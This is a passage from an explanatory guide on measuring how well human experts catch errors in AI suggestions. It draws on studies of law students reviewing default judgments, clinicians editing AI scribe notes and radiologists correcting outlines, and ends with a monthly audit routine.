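| 5 | 1.4 | 275 | 55 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 667 | 27 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2,139 | 22 |

Adding reviewers helps much more than giving each one more items. With fewer than 20 reviewers in each arm, no number of items would be enough. At a realistic error rate of 5%, a reviewer has to check about 100 suggestions to see five errors, compared with ten if half were wrong. Checking 100 suggestions at 15 seconds each takes 25 minutes, which is still manageable.

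Few teams have 110 expert reviewers. Pinterest, for example, had eight curators. A small team can have each reviewer use both designs, on different items and in random order, and compare each person's two results. This removes much of the variation between reviewers, although habits from the first design may carry over to the second. The team should also decide in advance how large a difference would change its choice, so it doesn't run a large test to detect a gap too small to matter.

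### Law students reviewing court cases

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, came closer to testing suggestions in professional work. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can issue a default judgment in favor of the company that sued. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County first check the company's documents against more than a dozen legal requirements, taking about four minutes per case.

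Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such a judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller payment, and 32% needed amendments before the judgment was granted. They then built software that marks each of seven requirements as satisfied or not and quotes the relevant passages from the case files.

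Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the software. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. On the average requirement, students with the software were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds instead of 49. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment.

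Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right about 88% of the time without the software and 94% with it. The software alone was right about 93% of the time, only about one percentage point less than students using it, and that difference may be due to chance.

For defects that needed an amendment, students improved more at accepting valid cases than at rejecting defective ones. With the software, they accepted 82% of valid cases, up from 69%, and rejected 89% of defective cases, up from 86%. For the most serious defects, they rejected 9 of 11 cases with the software and 8 of 11 without it. Detection improved most clearly for cases that should have led to a smaller payment, where students caught 17 of 18 with the software and 11 of 18 without it.

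The software made about 1,400 recommendations, of which about 100 were wrong. Students corrected most of the wrong ones, but students working without the software tended to get slightly more of those items right. The study therefore found some over-reliance, but the benefit of the correct recommendations outweighed it. The study can't show whether errors close to the right answer are better than distant ones, because each requirement had only two possible answers and a student who noticed an error could fix it with one click.

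Some details of the study make its results harder to interpret. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which was usually the right answer. This could make slow reviewers look more accurate on valid cases and less accurate on defective ones. The comparison also uses 408 reviews, 204 from each group, although 66 students with 12 cases each would have produced 792.

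Court staff might benefit more or less than the students did. They have more experience but less time, and they don't normally work from the explicit checklist that both groups of students used. The court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with serious defects, so comparing against unaided students was a stricter test than comparing against current practice. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, partly because reviewers' reliance on the software may change after weeks of use.

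## Checking the system in daily expert use

Reviewers may check less carefully once the software has been right for months, so a team has to keep measuring after testing ends. The software can easily log what reviewers do with every suggestion, but the log contains only the reviewer's final answer, which may be wrong.

### What the logs leave out

| Logged number | Apparent good news | Another possible reason |
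|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (suggestions left unchanged) | It rises | Reviewers miss more errors |
| Size of edits | It falls | Reviewers fix only the obvious errors |
| Review time | It falls | Reviewers skim |
| Later reversals (final answers that somebody changes afterwards) | They fall | Nobody has looked at the items again |

If reviewers accept every right suggestion, the acceptance rate is a + (1 − a)(1 − q), where a is the accuracy and q is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Systems A and B from the first comparison, with accuracies of 80% and 76%, would have acceptance rates of 82% and 80.8%. If reviewers caught only 70% of system B's errors instead of 80%, its acceptance rate would rise to 83.2%, which is higher than system A's even though B is less accurate.

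Later reversals are stronger evidence of an error, because somebody had a reason to change the answer. They take time to appear, so a team should compare items of the same age, for example by counting changes within 90 days. Otherwise, the latest month will look best. The count still leaves out any wrong category that nobody looks at again.

### Notes that nobody edited

Much of the recent evidence on edits comes from *AI scribes*, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used one for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports edit data for 960 of those notes. The doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

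The edit data don't show whether all 143 unedited notes were right or some had errors. They could all have been right, since doctors found no problems in 68% of a separate set of 356 drafts. But 5.3% of the drafts in that set had an error that could cause serious harm. If the unedited notes were typical of those drafts, seven or eight of them went into patients' records with such an error.

Heavy editing is just as ambiguous. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect score, yet the median note in their specialty had 34.4% of its words changed. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed clinicians gave billing, legal protection and specialty norms as reasons for editing. At Davis, individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, so a hospital learns more by comparing each doctor with their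 own earlier months than with colleagues. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes.

A lack of edits can mean that nobody read the draft, though researchers often take it as good news. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians in Catalonia left 26% of drafts unedited, and interpret this as a sign of high quality. Their timing analysis left out reviews shorter than 10 seconds, which makes sense for estimating how long a proper review takes. But those short reviews are the best evidence of notes that nobody read, so a hospital should count them separately.

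*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* treats a fall in the average number of revisions, from 1.36 to 1.26, as a sign that AI didn't make review more work. But the change wasn't significantly different from the change in a control group, and less careful checking could also reduce the number of revisions.

Time logs can mislead if some people use the software for more of their work than others. In a network of emergency departments, clinicians spent 22 seconds less editing each AI-assisted note than each ordinary one. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* also compares the two kinds of note within each of 164 clinicians who wrote both. In that comparison, AI-assisted notes took a median of about 10 seconds longer, with a 95% interval from one minute faster to a minute and a half slower. The 22-second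 difference may only have reflected which clinicians were using the AI tool.

### What doctors change in a drafted note

An AI scribe at a Melbourne emergency department erred mostly by leaving things out. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared 248 of its drafts with the notes that doctors filed. The drafts contained about 44,600 words. Doctors added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274, with a median of 50 words added and none deleted per note.

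The doctors made 872 additions, and 83% contained information already in the transcript, so the scribe had received most of the missing information but left it out. The log includes only the omissions that doctors remembered to fill, so the drafts may have been missing more.

Akhlaghi and colleagues estimate that the scribe saved 7.1 hours over the 248 notes, or 103 seconds per note, but they calculated this from average typing and reading speeds and did not time the doctors. The saving would disappear if doctors took 103 seconds longer to check a draft against what happened than to read it, unless writing a note without the scribe also takes thinking time beyond the typing. The word counts are approximate too, because the drafts plus the net additions come to about 60,500 words but the final notes contained 54,140.

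*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. One passage could involve several kinds of change.

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
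| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Everyday or medical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians were often correcting facts that affect treatment. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which corrects the dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. The study can't show how often drafts need such corrections, because Guo and colleagues chose only notes that clinicians had edited. They also had no separate code for shortening or reorganizing text, although they describe it as one of five common patterns.

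*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians at Irvine mostly deleted, combined and reorganized text, so much of their editing seems to have been shortening. This is almost the opposite of what the Melbourne doctors did. A hospital should look at its own edits before deciding whether its drafts are too long or too short.

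A hospital also shouldn't look only at the largest edits. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Changing one word corrects the note, so a log sorted by edit size would put this error near the bottom. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing with AI, proposes weighting edits by the kind of information they change. A hospital could start more simply, by listing every edit that changes a drug, a dose or a negating word such as "no".

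### A figure from before AI scribes

In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes for dentists, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software typed the doctor's words, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The figures are therefore not strong evidence that doctors catch the errors in AI drafts.

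| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists eliminated 91% of the errors, and the doctors about half of the rest. Most hospitals with an AI scribe have no transcriptionist, so they shouldn't expect the full reduction. The doctors might have caught more than half if they had seen the text first, since the errors the transcriptionists missed were probably harder to spot.

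The task was also different. Speech recognition is meant to type everything the doctor dictates, and many of its errors are obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". An AI scribe selects what to include, so it can omit things from a note that still reads well.

### Scans, legal summaries, translations and code

Edit times are much more informative when somebody also checks the final result. Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, timed a radiologist outlining internal bleeding on CT scans of 57 injured patients. For each scan, the radiologist drew one outline from scratch, corrected one by a trained medical student and corrected one by a model, with at least two weeks between sessions. The table shows median times.

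| Site of the bleeding | From scratch | Correcting the student | Correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (19 scans) | 422 s | 101 s | 99 s |
| Abdomen (19 scans) | 802 s | 236 s | 84 s |
| Pelvis (19 scans) | 602 s | 221 s | 53 s |
| All 57 scans | 602 s | 193 s | 69 s |

A radiologist who didn't know where each outline came from scored them all from 1 to 9. The corrected model outlines averaged 8.4, compared with 7.7 for the corrected student outlines and 7.8 for those drawn from scratch. These scores make it unlikely that the correction times were short because the first radiologist had stopped checking, which the times alone could not have ruled out.

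The model's outlines were faster to correct than the student's only where they were better to begin with. On chest scans, the uncorrected outlines scored about the same (7.3 for the model and 7.5 for the student) and took equally long to correct. On pelvic scans, the model scored 8.5 and the student 6.2, and the model's outlines took a quarter as long to correct. However, a single radiologist made all the corrections, and others might work differently.

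Legal summaries have the same problem with omissions as hospital notes, but their sources are much longer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for summaries of depositions, the transcripts of sworn testimony before a trial. The nine test transcripts average about 3,760 lines. A language model extracts a list of facts with page and line numbers, then marks whether the summary covers each one fully, partly or not at all.

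Farzi and colleagues did not test the prototype with lawyers. They cite an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced legal experts' editing time, but faster editing could again mean less checking. A firm could run the same comparison on finished summaries as well as drafts. Facts still missing after review would show what reviewers had overlooked, as long as the list of facts was complete.

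Sarti and colleagues found from their logs that editing time in translation depends heavily on the translator. Average editing time could therefore fall from one month to the next simply because faster translators handled more of the texts.

One program in Dibia and colleagues' study lacked a needed absolute value. Adding it would appear in a log as a tiny edit, and missing the error would leave no edit. Because a computer can run code, tests on accepted code can find some of these missed errors without a second reviewer, but only those the tests cover.

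### When reviewed answers become training data

Many teams want to retrain their model on reviewers' final answers, which cost nothing extra to collect. System B's reviewers miss 48 errors per 1,000 suggestions, so even if they repair all the others, 4.8% of the final answers are wrong. If these errors are random, a new model may learn little from them. But if most of them are clocks with lights that curators left classified as lamps, the new model will learn to make the same mistake. If the team then tests the model on answers from the same records, this mistake will count as correct.

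Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, studied where repeated retraining might lead. They asked 1,408 people to solve puzzles by packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit, and analysed the results of 1,289 of them. Some participants worked alone, and others received suggestions from one of six models. The researchers could calculate the best possible solution to each puzzle, which a company usually can't do for its own work.

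The worst model's suggestions were worth 72% of the best possible value, and people who saw them reached 89.4%. A new model that imitated those people perfectly would start at 89.4%, and the next group could improve on it slightly. The best model scored 92.0% and the people using it 92.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If this cycle repeated, scores would therefore level off at an estimated 92%, slightly above the 90.9% that people reached without suggestions.

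This result is encouraging, but Sühr and colleagues estimated the loop from six separate groups, assuming that each new model would copy people perfectly, rather than retraining a model on each group's answers. Participants could also see the value of their own solution and the suggested one, and some still submitted the worse one. A curator has no such score, so a shop might see less improvement.

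If reviewers made suggestions worse on average, the same process would make the model steadily worse. This did not happen in the experiment, but the theory allows it. A company that measures its model only against reviewers' answers can't tell whether the model is improving or declining, because a model that copies its reviewers will agree with them in both cases.

Even a correct edit can be bad training data. If a doctor adds a test result that the model never received, training on the edited note teaches the model to write test results without evidence. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits documented with a commercial scribe and estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes included at least one change that the model's input didn't support. The Melbourne figures are similar. Doctors there made 150 additions that were not in the transcript, and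 if these were scattered randomly, about 45% of the 248 notes would contain at least one.

Real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of training on simulated ones. They had three small language models draft summaries of hospital stays, then had a larger model, GPT-5.5, edit each draft to match a doctor's summary of the same stay. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the doctors' but less faithful to the patient records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

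Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In nine cases, they judged the summary from the model trained only on supported edits to be at least as well grounded in the records as the original model's. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary to be better grounded than the one from the model trained on all edits.

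Ten patients is a small sample, and real edits may be harder to sort than simulated ones. In one check, the sorting software agreed with clinicians on 78% of edits. Still, a team can partly avoid this sorting problem by training only on corrections that someone has confirmed and that the model could have worked out from its input.

### A monthly routine

The cheapest audit is to have reviewers recheck their own work. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes of their own for safety. This can reveal careless slips, but a doctor who has forgotten part of a conversation will probably not remember it during the audit. O'Kane and colleagues recommend auditing both edited and unedited notes, timing the edits, and recording errors that survived review. A shop could build on this with the following routine:

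1. **Blind second review.** Draw a random sample of finished products, including those that curators accepted unchanged. A second curator categorizes each one without seeing the suggestion or the first answer, and a third settles any disagreements.
2. **Items without suggestions.** Leave the category field empty for a random 2% of new products, and include some of these in the second review.
3. **Planted errors.** Insert a few, and have the software restore the right category before the product goes on sale.
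4. **Monthly figures.** Use the settled answers to calculate accuracy, the share of errors caught, the share of final answers that are wrong, and the average error distance over all items and over wrong items.
5. **A withdrawal rule.** Decide in advance when to stop showing suggestions for a type of product.

Two doctors would write different notes even if both were right. So before seeing the system's draft, the second reviewer should check the final note against the recording or transcript for missing or wrong facts.

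If the shop reviews 400 products a month and 5% of suggestions are wrong, it can estimate accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. But the sample would contain only about 20 wrong suggestions, so an observed catch rate of 80% could be off by 18 points either way. Six months of samples would reduce that margin to about 7 points.

Planting errors is a faster way to measure the catch rate. In a month with 5,000 products, 50 planted errors would raise the error rate only from 5% to 6%. If they resemble real errors, they would measure the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. The shop has to keep them out of the training data and the ordinary accuracy figures. Planting a false dose in a live patient record is too dangerous, even with software meant to remove it, so a hospital should use copies of old records in a separate session.

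The products without suggestions show how long curators take unaided and how often they make mistakes. They also provide training labels that no suggestion has influenced. If curators become less accurate on these products over time, they may be losing skill, which Yazdany's monitoring platform tracks.

The team should calculate error distance from the settled answers rather than the edit log, because the log includes only errors that curators caught. Suppose half of the errors are one link from the right category and half are five links away, for a true average of 3. If curators catch 80% of the near errors and 90% of the far ones, the average in the log is 3.1. If they become careless and catch only 40% of the near errors but still 90% of the far ones, the logged average rises to 3.8. The model would seem to be making worse errors when only the checking had changed. The team also has to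 use the same version of the category tree each month, or reorganizing the tree could look like a change in the model.

For the withdrawal rule, suppose the shop will tolerate wrong final categories for 2% of lighting products. It could review 100 of these products blind each month and stop showing suggestions for lighting if six or more have the wrong final category. If the true rate is 2%, the rule will trigger by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the true rate is 10%, it will trigger in about 94% of months. If the true rate is 5%, it will trigger in only 38% of months, so a moderate problem could take several months to find.

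At a minute each, 100 blind reviews take one curator an hour and 40 minutes, plus time to settle disagreements. The shop can't do this for thousands of categories, so it should start with those where a wrong answer costs the most, such as products with unusual tax rates. When the rule triggers, the shop should compare the error rate with the rate for lighting products that had no suggestions. If curators make as many errors on those, the category rules may be the problem, and withdrawing suggestions won't help. Otherwise, the shop should leave the field empty for that type of product until a new model does better in a test with reviewers.
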